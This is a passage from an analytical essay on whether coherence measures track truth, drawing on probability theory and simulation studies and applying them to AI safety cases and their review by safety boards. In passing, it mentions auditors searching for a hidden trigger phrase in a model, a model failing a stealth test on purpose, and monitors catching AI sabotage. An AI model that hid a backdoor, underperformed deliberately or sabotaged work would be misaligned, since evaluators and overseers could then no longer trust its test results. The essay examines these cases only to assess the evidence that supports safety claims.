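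By 2011 Huemer had also changed his mind, and thought that his refutation had used the wrong definitions. Under his new definition, a report lacks credibility of its own if it leaves the probability of A unchanged when the other witness does not report A. He replaced the old independence condition with the requirement that, given one report, the other is more likely if A is true than if A is false. The two reports can meet both conditions and still jointly raise the probability of A.

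The new conditions guarantee such a rise, although the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that a critic could call this defence incomplete because nobody has shown that they do. Given one report, A is more probable if the other report is present than if it is absent. If the other report is absent, A has its original probability, so with both reports A must be more probable than it was originally.

But this argument supports Lewis's position. Before the second witness reports, the probability of A given the first report is an average over two cases. If the second witness confirms A, the probability is higher than the prior, and if not, it equals the prior, so the average is higher than the prior too. Suppose two independent witnesses are each right 70% of the time, and a claim has a prior probability of 0.5. One witness asserting the claim raises its probability to 0.7. If the second also asserts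 it, the probability rises to 0.84, and if not, it returns to 0.5. These witnesses meet Huemer's definition of lacking credibility, but each one's report is still evidence for the claim.

William Roche suggested in 2010 that BonJour instead meant that a single report leaves its claim no more likely to be true than false. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.1 and one report raises it to 0.5. A second, independent report of the same quality then raises it to 0.9. Roche's reading fairly describes how agreement can turn doubt into confidence, but the first report is still useful on its own, because it multiplies the claim's probability by five.

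Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, accepts the theorem but disputes the conclusions philosophers have drawn from it. He describes noticing an odd shadow in his small son's bedroom one night and dismissing it. A day later the boy said something like "snake", and a few days after that the boy's six-year-old sister said it too, apparently in play. Poston thinks that none of these events was evidence of anything when it happened. He saw that each had been a sign of a snake only when he noticed that they fit together, and he found one after emptying the room of furniture.

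On his account, coherence can change which facts count as evidence. Under the theorem, if the reports support a claim together, they must also support it singly, but a person can recognise either kind of support first. He compares this to taking for granted that a coin is fair and then seeing 723 heads in 1,000 flips. Someone who gave fairness a probability of exactly 1 could never revise it by ordinary Bayesian updating, but it would be absurd not to reconsider.

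Poston therefore allows a person who notices that the evidence is coherent to replace their old probabilities with new ones. He also offers a second model, which keeps ordinary updating and lets a person learn the statement "the evidence is coherent". In this model, a report lacks credibility if it doesn't raise the probability of the claim when the evidence is not coherent. If "coherent" just means that both witnesses have made the report, the two witnesses who are right 70% of the time satisfy all his conditions. The model therefore does not show that agreement creates credibility from nothing.

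The proposal to replace one's probabilities is more interesting. One could object that Poston gave the snake a tiny probability all along and that each event raised it slightly. He replies that a rational person might have updated this way but didn't have to. That seems right, and a safety reviewer who has dismissed several odd log entries one by one would do well to look at them again if they point to the same fault. But a coherence measure can't show how much more credible the entries have become, because it ignores how reliable they are.

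In another paper from 2021, which the Stanford Encyclopedia cites, Poston argues that the defeat of BonJour's view results from the probabilistic framework and does not carry over to Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence. This may help coherentists who are willing to do without probabilities, but it doesn't help defend the coherence measures, which are defined entirely in terms of probabilities.

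### Olsson's theorem

When every report has some credibility and the sources are independent and equally reliable, more coherence still does not imply a higher probability. Olsson proved this in 2005, even for the simplest case Lewis considered, where two witnesses say the same thing.

Schippers (2015), in *The Problem of Coherence and Truth Redux*, sets out the model. Each witness is either completely reliable or completely unreliable, and nobody knows which. A reliable witness asserts A if and only if A is true. An unreliable one picks a story at random and asserts A with a probability equal to A's prior, whether or not A is true. With a for the prior of A and r for the probability that a witness is reliable, a witness asserts A with probability r + (1 − r)a if A is true and (1 − r)a if it is false. Bayes' theorem then gives:

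P(A given both reports) = a[r + (1 − r)a]² / {a[r + (1 − r)a]² + (1 − a)[(1 − r)a]²}

The table works this out for witnesses who each have a 10% chance of being reliable:

| Prior of A | Shogenji score | A after one report | A after both reports | Chance that the first witness is reliable, after both reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
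| 0.01 | 100 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

The Shogenji score rises all the way down the table, but the probability of A after both reports falls from 0.60 to 0.33 before it rises to 0.93. A more specific claim starts with a lower probability, but two unreliable witnesses are also less likely to agree on it by chance, so their agreement is better evidence that they are reliable. The lower starting probability matters more as the prior drops from 0.5 to 0.1, and the agreement matters more once the prior is below about 0.09.

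Suppose two auditors of this quality examine an AI model for a hidden phrase that makes it misbehave. If they name the same phrase out of 1,000 equally likely candidates, the probability that they are right is 0.93. With only ten candidates, it would be 0.33. If they instead both say that the model has no such phrase, a claim with a prior probability of 0.8, the probability that they are right is 0.84, even though the Shogenji score is only 1.25. Safety cases mostly contain claims of this last kind, which developers expected to be true before testing, so agreement on them is not very striking.

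The dip also occurs in Poston's presentation of Olsson's model, where either both witnesses are reliable or neither is. The four probabilities are then 0.59, 0.57, 0.92 and 0.99, and the probability is lowest, at 0.48, when the prior is about 0.24.

Olsson's proof relies on the fact that which of two claims is more probable, given the witnesses' testimony, can depend on r, the probability that each witness is reliable. With r = 0.1, a claim with a prior of 0.01 ends up more probable than one with a prior of 0.1, at 0.60 against 0.33. With r = 0.001, the witnesses are almost certainly guessing, and the first claim ends up less probable, at 0.01 against 0.10. Any measure that gives the two cases different scores therefore ranks them in the wrong order at one of these values of r.

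In this model, changing the reliability can reverse which of two claims is more probable only if their priors add up to less than 1, so a claim with a prior of 0.9 always stays more probable than one with a prior of 0.5. But a measure that scores those two claims differently must also score at least one of them differently from a claim with a prior of 0.01, and the order can be reversed between that third claim and either of the first two.

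The theorem shows that no measure can be both truth-conducive and informative in this setting. A measure is informative here if its score for two reports of the same claim depends on how probable the claim was. Shogenji's measure, mean difference support and the Hartmann–Trpin measure are informative. Overlap, Fitelson's measure and Roche's always give identical claims a score of 1, so the theorem does not apply to them.

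Meijs and Douven saw this as a way out, and Schippers agrees. Several philosophers, including Fitelson, Bovens and Hartmann, think any good measure must give identical claims the top score. For them, Olsson has only found another reason to avoid measures that don't.

That solution no longer works once the two witnesses make slightly different claims. Suppose each claim has a prior of 0.001 and is 99% likely to be true if the other is. The overlap is 0.98, and with r = 0.1 the probability that both claims are true, given the reports, is 0.93. Two witnesses who make the identical claim with a prior of 0.1 have an overlap of 1 but a probability of only 0.33. Fitelson's and Roche's measures also give the identical claims a score of 1 and the nearly identical claims a score just below 1. All three measures therefore rank the identical claims higher, even though they are less probable given the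 reports.

A defender of overlap can object that this comparison is unfair because the priors are so different. Olsson's theorem differs most from Bovens and Hartmann's on this point. Olsson fixes the initial probability that a witness is reliable but lets the prior of the claims vary, whereas Bovens and Hartmann also fix the claims' joint prior probability. If Olsson did the same, he would have nothing to compare, since two reports of one claim with a fixed prior always get the same score. Bovens and Hartmann's proof needs sets of three claims, but their result then applies to overlap without being open to the objection about priors.

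The theorems also treat reliability differently. In Olsson's model, agreement changes how reliable the witnesses seem, as the last column of the table shows. Bovens and Hartmann keep the likelihood ratio fixed in their detailed proof, whatever the witnesses say, but indicate that the result also holds for the kind of model Olsson uses.

### Other things that coherence might lead to

A long safety case almost certainly contains at least one false claim, so the probability that every claim is true may be the wrong measure. Schippers looked for other benefits that coherence might guarantee but found few.

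Merricks proposed looking at particular beliefs. No existing coherence measure guarantees that the individual claims in a more coherent set are more probable. The monitoring cases show that Shogenji's measure can give a higher score to a set whose claims are much less probable. If the tests have x = 0.2, the established developer's two claims have probabilities of 0.97 and 0.89 after the reports, and their Shogenji score is 0.95. The start-up's two claims have probabilities of 0.54 and 0.62, but their score is 3.57.

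Schippers then weakened the measures to partial orderings, but for many of them this also fails to restore the link between coherence and the truth of particular beliefs. The one exception he found defines support as the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence, as Roche's measure does. This is not much of a success for coherence, since independent claims can support each other in that sense merely by being likely.

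Another possibility is that coherent theories are closer to the truth, even if they are not entirely true. Philosophers call this closeness verisimilitude. For simple theories that assert or deny individual facts, one measure subtracts the number of facts the theory gets wrong from the number it gets right, then divides the result by the total number of facts. If there are three facts, a theory that gets two right and is silent on the third scores 2/3, while a theory that gets one right and one wrong scores 0.

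These scores depend only on the facts, but coherence depends on the assessor's probabilities. An assessor who thinks the first fact makes the second unlikely will find the worse theory more coherent. Schippers therefore concludes that there is no general guarantee that a more coherent theory is closer to the truth. He thinks coherence might still bring theories closer to the truth in the long run if the probabilities took account of all the available evidence and people revised theories that conflicted with it, but he leaves this open.

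Schippers also considered Karl Popper's view that scientists want informative theories as well as probable ones, since a theory can be very probable just because it says almost nothing. He combined the two aims by averaging a theory's informativeness and its probability given the evidence. Greater coherence doesn't guarantee a higher average.

### Should more be held fixed?

All these results let something vary that a defender of coherence might want to hold fixed. Shogenji made the earliest proposal for holding something fixed in 1999, in reply to Klein and Warfield. He would compare only sets of claims whose individual probabilities have the same product. That product is the denominator of his measure, so among these sets a higher Shogenji score means a higher joint probability.

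Schippers found that no other existing measure passes this test. He counts this against the test rather than in favor of Shogenji's measure. Olsson (2001), in *Why Coherence is not Truth-conducive*, had already questioned Shogenji's reasons for holding the product fixed. Joint probability passes Klein and Warfield's original test without any conditions, and since it is such a poor measure of coherence, Olsson concluded that the test must be flawed.

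Schupbach's conditions from 2008, which also concern the reports, turn out to be similar. By Bayes' theorem:

P(all true given the reports) = P(all true) × P(the reports given all true) / P(the reports)

For sets of the same size, his conditions fix everything on the right-hand side except the prior probability that all the claims are true. They also fix the denominator of Shogenji's measure, so the score can rise only if that prior rises.

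The Stanford Encyclopedia, following Stefan Schubert, warns that philosophers who keep adding conditions may end up making coherence truth-conducive by definition. Lydia McGrew's 2016 proposal comes close to this in a different way. She asks whether the evidence is coherent with respect to some hypothesis, which need not be the claim that all the reports are true. This would suit a safety case, where the top-level claim is often not simply the sum of the claims below it. But McGrew counts a set of evidence as coherent in this way if it raises the probability of the hypothesis and every item in it contributes, so coherent evidence supports the hypothesis by definition.

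Some conditions are acceptable despite this objection. Nobody objects to holding the reliability of the sources fixed, because better witnesses make a story more believable whether or not it is coherent. A reasonable test for any further condition is whether a board could check it without first working out how probable the argument is, which is what it wants to learn from the score. Schupbach's conditions fail this test. To find the probability of receiving all the reports, the board would need the reliability of the sources and the probability of each possible number of false claims, and it could use those to calculate how probable the argument is without the score.

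Meijs and Douven's proposal to fix the separate probability of each claim passes the test, and for pairs it links coherence to truth. For example, with x = 1/3, the probability that both claims about Gemini are true is 0.89 if their joint probability starts at 0.65, and 0.75 if it starts at 0.50. The measures do not depend on the tests, so this guarantee is not true by definition.

However, it covers only the probability that both claims are true. DeepMind's second branch requires only that at least one is true. After the same tests, the probability of that is 0.98 in the more coherent version and 1 in the less coherent one.

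## Does coherence go with truth in most cases?

A single pair of sets that a measure ranks in the wrong order is enough to refute the claim that a more coherent set is always more probable. The impossibility theorems prove that such pairs exist, but don't show how common they are. A rule that is wrong in one comparison in a thousand fails the philosophers' test, as does one that is wrong half the time, but a safety board with little time would gladly use the first.

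In a simple case, Bovens and Hartmann's formula is enough to calculate how often a coherence measure ranks two arguments wrongly. Suppose the arguments have three claims each and the same joint probability, and the remaining probability is divided at random in each. Let d₁ be the first argument's probability of exactly one false claim minus the second's, and let d₃ be the same difference for all three claims being false. The first argument has the higher overlap if d₃ is above 0, and it is more probable after the reports if d₁ is less than x × d₃. Overlap therefore ranks two-thirds of pairs correctly when the tests are almost perfect (x near 0), rising to five-sixths when they are almost worthless (x near 1). Shogenji's measure does better if the claims within each argument are interchangeable. It then ranks the first argument higher if d₁ is less than d₃, and this ranking is correct in at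 least five-sixths of pairs at any level of reliability.

These fractions are calculated from the model, not taken from a published result, and they assume that every division of the probability is equally likely. They show that a measure can fail the theorem's requirement and still do clearly better than guessing.

### Angere's simulations

Soon after the theorems appeared, Staffan Angere argued in *The defeasible nature of coherentist justification* (2007) that coherence can indicate probability without being an infallible guide to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his computer simulations found that for almost every established measure, most cases of higher coherence were also cases of higher probability, though some measures did better than others. However, "most" is a weak standard, because a measure that was right 55% of the time would meet it, as would one that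 was right 95% of the time.

In *Coherence as a heuristic*, Angere (2008) asked how useful each measure is as a rule of thumb for someone assigning probabilities with only partial knowledge. With very little knowledge, all the measures he compared did about equally well, and so did the prior joint probability of the claims. The measures' performance differed more as he added knowledge.

The joint probability's good performance is a problem for the claim that coherence indicates truth, because even two unrelated claims can have a high joint probability. If the joint probability does as well as overlap or Shogenji's measure, those measures may work mainly because they have the joint probability in their numerators, rather than because they capture how well the claims fit together. A better experiment would hold the joint probability fixed and test whether coherence still indicated truth.

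### Hartmann and Trpin's simulations

Hartmann and Trpin did hold it fixed. They also changed the question. Angere had compared coherence with probability, while they wanted to know how well it separates sets whose claims are all true from sets that contain a falsehood. They borrowed the method from Igor Douven, who had used it in 2021 to test measures of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Each simulated case goes as follows:

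1. The program creates between 5 and 100 possible worlds and gives each a random probability.
2. For each claim, it picks at random the worlds in which the claim is true, and then the worlds in which a matching piece of evidence is true.
3. It keeps the case only if all the evidence can be true together and each piece of evidence makes its own claim more probable.
4. It picks the actual world at random from those in which all the evidence is true. The set counts as true if every claim in it is true in that world.
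5. It scores the claims on plain overlap, Meijs's averaged overlap, Koscholke and colleagues' version and the Hartmann–Trpin measure.

The sets contained two to seven claims, and the joint prior probability was 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. In one example with ten worlds and a joint probability of 0.5, three claims scored 1.66 on the Hartmann–Trpin measure, above its neutral point of 1. But the third claim was false in the actual world, which had a probability of 0.04.

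After every 100 cases, Hartmann and Trpin used logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome from a number, to see how well each measure predicted whether a set was true. They summarised the result as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true set gets a better score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect measure has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. They repeated this 100 times for each combination of settings, simulating millions of sets in total.

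All four measures beat chance. For sets of two, three or four claims, the differences between them were not statistically significant. For larger sets, the Hartmann–Trpin measure and Koscholke and colleagues' measure did about equally well, and both did significantly better than the other two. Hartmann and Trpin give the scores in charts, with scales running from 0.56 to 0.72 for the overall averages and from 0.55 to 0.80 for sets of seven claims. On average, then, even the best measure would give the false set a higher score than the true one in roughly a quarter of comparisons or more.

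The low values on those scales are less impressive than they look. A regression can link truth to either high or low scores, whichever fits the data. If Hartmann and Trpin fitted and tested each regression on the same 100 sets, as their description suggests, a measure unrelated to truth would average about 0.55 when half the sets were true. The higher values are well above that.

Hartmann and Trpin conclude that coherence is probably the "best available guide to truth" for people who lack more direct evidence, provided that true evidence supports the claims. In a shorter conference paper, *Coherence of Information* (2023), they say more cautiously that coherence indicates truth under certain conditions.

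The result depends heavily on these conditions. Hartmann and Trpin added the evidence because fairy tales can be highly coherent, so coherence must have some connection to the facts before it can indicate truth. The evidence in their simulations is always true and always favours the claim it goes with. A log recording that a model failed a stealth test is true evidence if the model did fail, even if it failed on purpose. But if a model with the stealth capability would fail just as often as one without it, the log does not make it any more probable that the model lacks the capability, and the case falls outside what they simulated.

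The experiment also doesn't justify "best available", because Hartmann and Trpin compared four coherence measures with one another and with chance, but not with other guides to truth. The obvious alternative is the probability of the claims given the evidence, which the program could have calculated from the same worlds. Their restriction to situations without more direct evidence may explain the omission. A safety board is seldom in such a situation, because a safety case includes test results.

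### When the evidence is biased

Later simulations by Trpin and Martin Justin, in *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, drop the assumption that the evidence is always true. Agents try to learn the probabilities in a small world, for instance how rain and a sprinkler affect whether the grass is wet. They receive 100 observations in each of 50 rounds. Ordinary agents accept every update, while others reject any update that lowers the coherence of the state of the world they think most likely.

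The filter helped against random errors when 30% of the observed values were wrong and the agents' starting beliefs were nearly accurate. In that case, the agents who filtered ended up 0.59 closer to the truth on a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. When only 5% of values were wrong and the starting beliefs were poor, they ended up 0.08 further away.

The filter never helped against biased evidence. Trpin and Justin gave agents some observations from a distorted version of the world, such as one in which a sprinkler manufacturer had played down the effect of rain. The agents who filtered did at best as well as the others and at worst 0.14 worse. The loss was small, but the filter sometimes accepted biased observations and rejected good ones. In *Coherentist Echo Chambers*, Justin and Trpin (2025) also report that reasoning from coherence can trap even rational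 agents in an echo chamber, even when no one intends it, so that they come to distrust outside sources.

These agents were filtering evidence rather than ranking two finished arguments, but a board does something similar if it dismisses a worrying test result because the rest of the safety case fits together well. Dismissing the result is sometimes justified when test errors are random. But if the developer chose tests that tend to understate what its model can do, the worrying result may be the accurate one.

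### Random claims and chosen claims

Hartmann and Trpin think their assumptions suit science, where evidence is usually at least somewhat reliable. Their fit with safety cases is more doubtful, even when the test results are honest, because the simulated claims were random, while the writer of a safety case picks claims that belong together, words them to fit and wants the reader to accept the conclusion. Most finished cases would probably score well, so the measures would have less variation to use than they had among the random sets.

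Letting authors rewrite drafts that fail makes a passing score weaker evidence that the claims are true. Suppose half of all draft safety cases contain only true claims, and 80% of those drafts score above the board's cut-off, compared with 40% of the rest. A draft that passes then has a 67% chance of containing only true claims. If every author whose draft fails can rewrite it up to three times, with the same chance of passing at each attempt, nearly all the true cases eventually pass, but so do 87% of the others. A case that passes then has only a 53% chance of containing only true claims. These numbers are invented, but the direction of the effect does not depend on them. The effect would be weaker if a low score prompted an author to run another test or fix the system, since that could turn a false claim into a true one.

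The simulated sets were also small, with at most seven claims, and one false claim made a whole set false. A safety case may contain dozens of claims, some of them minor, so nearly every long case would count as false by that standard. The simulations provide little evidence about which of two long cases has fewer or less serious errors. Hartmann and Trpin leave case studies from real science to future work, and comparable studies of safety cases would need a record of which past claims turned out to be true.

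### Weaker things that coherence may show

Some philosophers have accepted that coherence does not guarantee truth and have looked for something more modest that it does guarantee. Roche, in *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence*, argues that learning that a person's beliefs are coherent makes each of them more probable. He does not claim that coherence makes them highly probable, or that more coherence makes them more probable than less would. The argument needs no particular measure. Let p be one of the person's beliefs:

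1. If p is true, it is more probable that all the person's beliefs are true, because p is not among the possible errors.
2. True beliefs cannot contradict one another, so the truth of p also makes it more probable that the beliefs are consistent.
3. Only consistent beliefs can be coherent, so the truth of p makes coherence more probable as well.
4. Support runs in both directions. If p makes coherence more probable, coherence makes p more probable.

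The middle steps need an extra condition, because support does not always pass along a chain. If a playing card is a heart, it is more likely to be red, and if it is red, it is more likely to be a diamond, but no heart is a diamond. Roche therefore relies on a principle that includes such a condition. In the second step, the condition is that once we know whether all the beliefs are true, the truth of p must not make consistency less probable.

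The rise can be tiny. Suppose p has a probability of 0.80 and the claims in a safety case have a 10% chance of all being true. Suppose also that a case with at least one false claim has a 50% chance of being consistent, whether or not p is true. Learning that the case is consistent then raises the probability of p to 0.82. If careful editing makes 99% of the flawed cases consistent, the probability rises only to 0.8002.

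Roche's result applies to someone who knows only that the person holds the belief, not how the beliefs came about. A board, however, knows that a team wrote the document together and removed contradictions. In a coordinated deception the safeguard could fail, because a story that is false throughout can be perfectly consistent, and a true claim within it would be likely to clash with the rest.

The board might instead use coherence to judge whether its sources are reliable. Olsson and Schubert (2007), in *Reliability conducive measures of coherence*, called a measure reliability conducive if a higher score always makes it more probable that the sources are reliable. In the most basic case, Shogenji's measure passed, as did several of the measures that average mutual support, but several others failed or passed only trivially. This fits the earlier example of two witnesses who each have a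 10% chance of being reliable and report the same claim. As the Shogenji score rose, the probability of the claim fell before rising, but the probability that the first witness was reliable rose throughout.

Stefan Schubert later proved that no coherence measure is reliability conducive in general, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records. Even in the basic case, the effect is weak when a claim was already likely to be true, as most claims in a safety case are. If two such witnesses report something that already had a probability of 0.8, the probability that the first is reliable rises only from 0.10 to 0.102. Unreliable auditors would often agree that a model is safe because it was likely to be safe anyway.

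In 2005, Franz Dietrich and Luca Moretti found a more useful link, between overlap and indirect confirmation, in which evidence for one claim also supports another. Moretti's *Ways in which coherence is confirmation conducive* (2007) reviews two properties of this kind that some coherence measures satisfy. It adds two properties about gathering evidence, which the same measures also satisfy. Moretti thinks at least one of the new properties explains important uses of coherence in science and everyday life.

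The claims about Gemini show how support can spread. Suppose DeepMind tests only for stealth, and the result bears on awareness only through the connection between the two claims. As before, a model without the stealth fails the test with probability 0.9, and a model with it fails with probability 0.3. The claim that the model lacks the awareness starts at 0.70:

| Joint probability of the two claims | "Lacks the awareness" after a failed stealth test | "Lacks the awareness" after a passed stealth test |
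|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| 0.56 (independent) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

When two claims support each other, a test result that raises or lowers confidence in one does the same for the other. A developer with a coherent argument may therefore need fewer tests to establish it, but a single defeater can do more harm. This seems a better reason for a board to care about coherence than any general link with truth, because it helps the board decide which claim to test next.

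### Support for one conclusion

Coherence guarantees little about truth, but in 2007 Shogenji offered an explanation of why it looks like a sign of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists his paper among the attempts to explain the impossibility results. He considered several independent pieces of evidence for one hypothesis. The probability of the hypothesis then depends only on its prior probability and how strongly each piece supports it. The coherence of the evidence adds nothing, but strong individual support makes the pieces cohere, so coherence and high probability tend to appear together.

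For example, suppose a hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.5 and two independent tests both favour it. If each test has x = 1/3, the two results have a Shogenji score of 1.25, and the hypothesis's probability rises to 0.90. If each has x = 2/3, the score is only 1.04, and the probability rises to 0.69. The score here measures the fit between the test results, not between the claims they support. Someone who didn't know x could learn something about it from the results' coherence, but could ignore that coherence if they already knew x.

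In 2016, Lydia McGrew went further and built the hypothesis into the definition of coherence, so that every item of evidence must help make the hypothesis more probable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she offers several ways to make this precise. This definition does little to defend coherentism, but a board isn't trying to defend it.

Her approach suits a safety case because a safety case is meant to support one top-level claim, and scoring mutual support can reward material that does nothing for that claim. "Staff completed the oversight training in May" and "the company holds training certificates dated May" strongly support each other, but the certificates are little evidence of whether the staff would catch an AI system that was sabotaging their work. Scoring mutual support can also count against useful evidence, as it does with backup systems that seldom fail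 together.

We can apply McGrew's idea by treating DeepMind's second branch as the hypothesis, which is true if the model lacks at least one of the two abilities. With a joint probability of 0.65 and a failed test of each ability at x = 1/3, the two results are 7.6 times as probable if the branch is true as if it is false. The stealth result contributes a factor of 2.9 and the awareness result a further factor of 2.6. A result with a factor of 1 would add nothing to the argument, however well it matched the others. Someone who can't put numbers on the evidence can still ask whether each item would be less likely if the conclusion were false.

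A board should not rank arguments by this kind of support alone, because it leaves out how probable the conclusion was to begin with. If the two claims are independent, the same tests support DeepMind's branch by a factor of only 6.6, but its probability rises from 0.94 to 0.99 instead of from 0.85 to 0.98.

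## What if the pieces of evidence are not independent?

Bovens and Hartmann's model assumes that reports are conditionally independent, meaning that each depends only on whether its own claim is true. Reports from witnesses who have conferred violate this assumption. So do results from two safety tests that share a scoring program, because one fault in the program could make both results wrong.

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.5, and a report arrives with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. One report raises the claim's probability to 0.80, and a second, independent report raises it to 0.94. But if the second report is a copy of the first, it follows the first whether or not the claim is true, so the probability stays at 0.80.

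The value of the second report depends on its likelihood ratio once the first has arrived:

x = P(second report given the first, if the claim is false) / P(second report given the first, if the claim is true)

x is 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4 for the independent report and 1 / 1 = 1 for the copy, the same as for a worthless test. A coherence score computed from the claims does not reflect this difference, because both reports assert the same claim. The score is 2 on Shogenji's measure and 1 on overlap, whether or not one report is a copy of the other.

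Olsson thought that a tiny influence of one report on another would not entirely cancel the effect of their agreement. For two reports, that seems right. If there is a 10% chance that the second merely copies the first, the two together still raise the claim to 0.92. With more reports, the same small chance of copying matters far more:

| Agreeing reports | All certainly independent | 10% chance that all repeat one source |
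|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.95 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | 0.90 |
| 20 | above 0.999 | 0.82 |

In the last column, each report after the fourth makes the claim less probable. Ten independent sources of this quality would all report a true claim only 11% of the time, so ten matching reports begin to suggest copying.

### What produced the agreement?

Scoring how well the reports fit together, instead of how well the claims they support do, makes the problem of copying worse. The independent reports have a Shogenji score of 1.36, while the report and its copy score 2, because each guarantees the other.

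Wheeler and Scheines, in *Coherence and Confirmation Through Causation*, argue that whether coherent evidence supports a hypothesis depends on what made the evidence coherent. In their example, two witnesses give police the same detailed account of Mrs White murdering her employer, Dr Black. The police then learn that the second witness was nowhere near the scene and only repeated what the first had told her to say. The two statements agree as closely as before, but the first witness's instructions now explain the agreement, rather than the murder.

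Wheeler and Scheines first look for a better score, focused correlation. This is the Shogenji score that the reports would have if the hypothesis were true, divided by their ordinary Shogenji score. It is 1 / 1.36, or 0.74, for the independent reports and 1.25 / 2, or 0.63, for the report and its copy, so it correctly ranks the independent reports higher. Wheeler and Scheines prove that focused correlation always ranks two pairs correctly when they share one report and all the reports are equally strong individually.

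This is a smaller achievement than it sounds. For a hypothesis H, the formula rearranges to:

Focused correlation = P(H given both reports) × P(H) / [P(H given the first) × P(H given the second)]

If the prior and the strength of each report are fixed, only the probability of H given both reports can vary. Ranking pairs of reports by focused correlation then gives the same order as ranking them by that probability, which an assessor must already know to calculate the score.

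*Focused Correlation, confirmation, and the jigsaw puzzle of variable evidence* (Schlosshauer and Wheeler, 2010) extends the result to reports of unequal strength, within limits. As Wheeler and Scheines state them, those limits amount to requiring that one pair make the hypothesis more probable than the other, which is what a board would be using the score to find out.

The result also depends on using Shogenji's measure. Suppose two other tests, each as strong as before, both favour the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.06 if it is false. Together they raise the claim's probability to 0.93, slightly less than the independent pair's 0.94. If focused correlation used overlap instead of Shogenji's measure, it would wrongly rank the new pair higher, at 1.33 against 1.29 for the independent pair.

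Wheeler and Scheines's results about causes are more useful. They draw an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and assume that once you know a fact's direct causes, you learn nothing more about it from facts it does not influence. If the hypothesis causes each report and nothing else connects them, the reports are conditionally independent given the hypothesis. The correlation between two reports is then the product of their correlations with the hypothesis, which in the example above is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. As Shogenji had also argued, the coherence of such reports reflects only their individual strength. Two equally strong pairs of reports with the same prior probabilities therefore cannot differ in coherence. Wheeler and Scheines regard this result as a simpler and more general version of Olsson's theorem.

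In other structures, a piece of evidence can cohere with the rest without adding support. A windfall for Black might give White a motive for murder, and a newspaper might report that Black is rich. The two facts fit together very well, but once the police know about the windfall, the newspaper report adds no evidence about the murder. Testimony from a witness who saw the murder would always add some, however weak the witness. Similarly, a log of a failed stealth test and a summary written from that log are highly coherent, but a board that has read the log gets no further evidence from the summary.

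Evidence with no coherence can also be better than coherent evidence. Suppose a company stops a sabotage attempt if and only if its monitor raises an alarm and its staff investigate. The two events are independent, and each has a probability of 0.5. Learning that the monitor raised an alarm increases the probability that the company stopped the attempt from 0.25 to 0.5, and then learning that the staff investigated increases it to 1. Because the two events are independent, their Shogenji score is 1, which is neutral.

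We can replace the fact about the staff with an audit report that always arrives if the company stopped the attempt and arrives a third of the time if it did not. On its own, the audit report is just as strong, since it also raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.50. The alarm and the audit report cohere, with a score of 1.33, but together they raise the probability to only 0.75.

Wheeler and Scheines mostly compare sets of two items and exclude claims that are logically related, so their results do not apply directly to a whole safety case. The assessor also has to draw the arrows correctly, and two assessors might disagree about them.

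### Safety arguments with two legs

Engineers have long hoped that different kinds of evidence would protect an argument the way backup systems of different designs protect a plant. Bloomfield and Littlewood examined this idea for software in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) considers it for AI. The paper analyses part of an argument about cyber misuse, predicts that high confidence will be very hard to achieve, and suggests that several diverse sub-arguments might help.

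How much multiple sub-arguments would help depends on what they share. Littlewood and Wright (2007) worked this out for an idealised software safety system in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*. The claim is that the system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. One leg of the argument is testing, with no failures in thousands of trials. The other is verification, a logical check that the system meets its specification.

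The testing leg relies on an oracle, which decides whether the system's output was right, and a faulty oracle might miss failures. The verification leg relies on the specification, and a system can meet a faulty specification and still be dangerous. Someone who misunderstood what the system should do might get both the oracle and the specification wrong.

Littlewood and Wright represented this as a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with a table of probabilities for each. The variables are the system's true failure rate, whether the specification and the oracle are correct, the verification and test results, and whether the assessor accepts the claim. They cautiously assumed that every system passes verification against a faulty specification and that a faulty oracle never reports a failure. With these assumptions, twelve adjustable numbers describe an expert's beliefs.

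Shared errors can greatly increase the doubt that remains after both legs of an argument succeed. In one version, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong, and verification against a correct specification never makes mistakes. If the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, the remaining doubt is 0.00022. If the oracle and the specification are always wrong together, it is 0.098, more than 400 times as high.

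In Littlewood and Wright's most encouraging example, each leg alone leaves a doubt of about 0.12 and both together leave 0.045. Multiplying the two doubts, as if the legs were unrelated, would have given 0.014. Even 0.045 is probably too optimistic. Littlewood and Wright describe the correctness of the specification and of the oracle as positively related, but the probabilities they list make the relation negative: the oracle has a 29% chance of being wrong if the specification is wrong, and a 62% chance if it is right. Their formula reproduces 0.045 only with these figures. Keeping the overall chance of each error the same but changing the relation between them gives:

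| Relation between specification and oracle errors | Doubt after both legs succeed |
|---|---|
| One makes the other less likely (as listed) | 0.045 |
| Unrelated | 0.069 |
| One makes the other more likely, to the same degree | 0.091 |

In another of their examples, the relation is positive. Verification alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, testing alone leaves 0.074, and both together leave 0.062, so adding verification to testing reduces the doubt only slightly.

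Adding a second piece of favorable evidence can even lower confidence in a claim. In another example, confidence starts at 0.8001. Successful verification alone raises it to 0.9659, and 10,006 tests without a failure alone raise it to 0.9996. With both, confidence is only 0.9671, so adding the successful verification to the test results multiplies the remaining doubt by almost 90.

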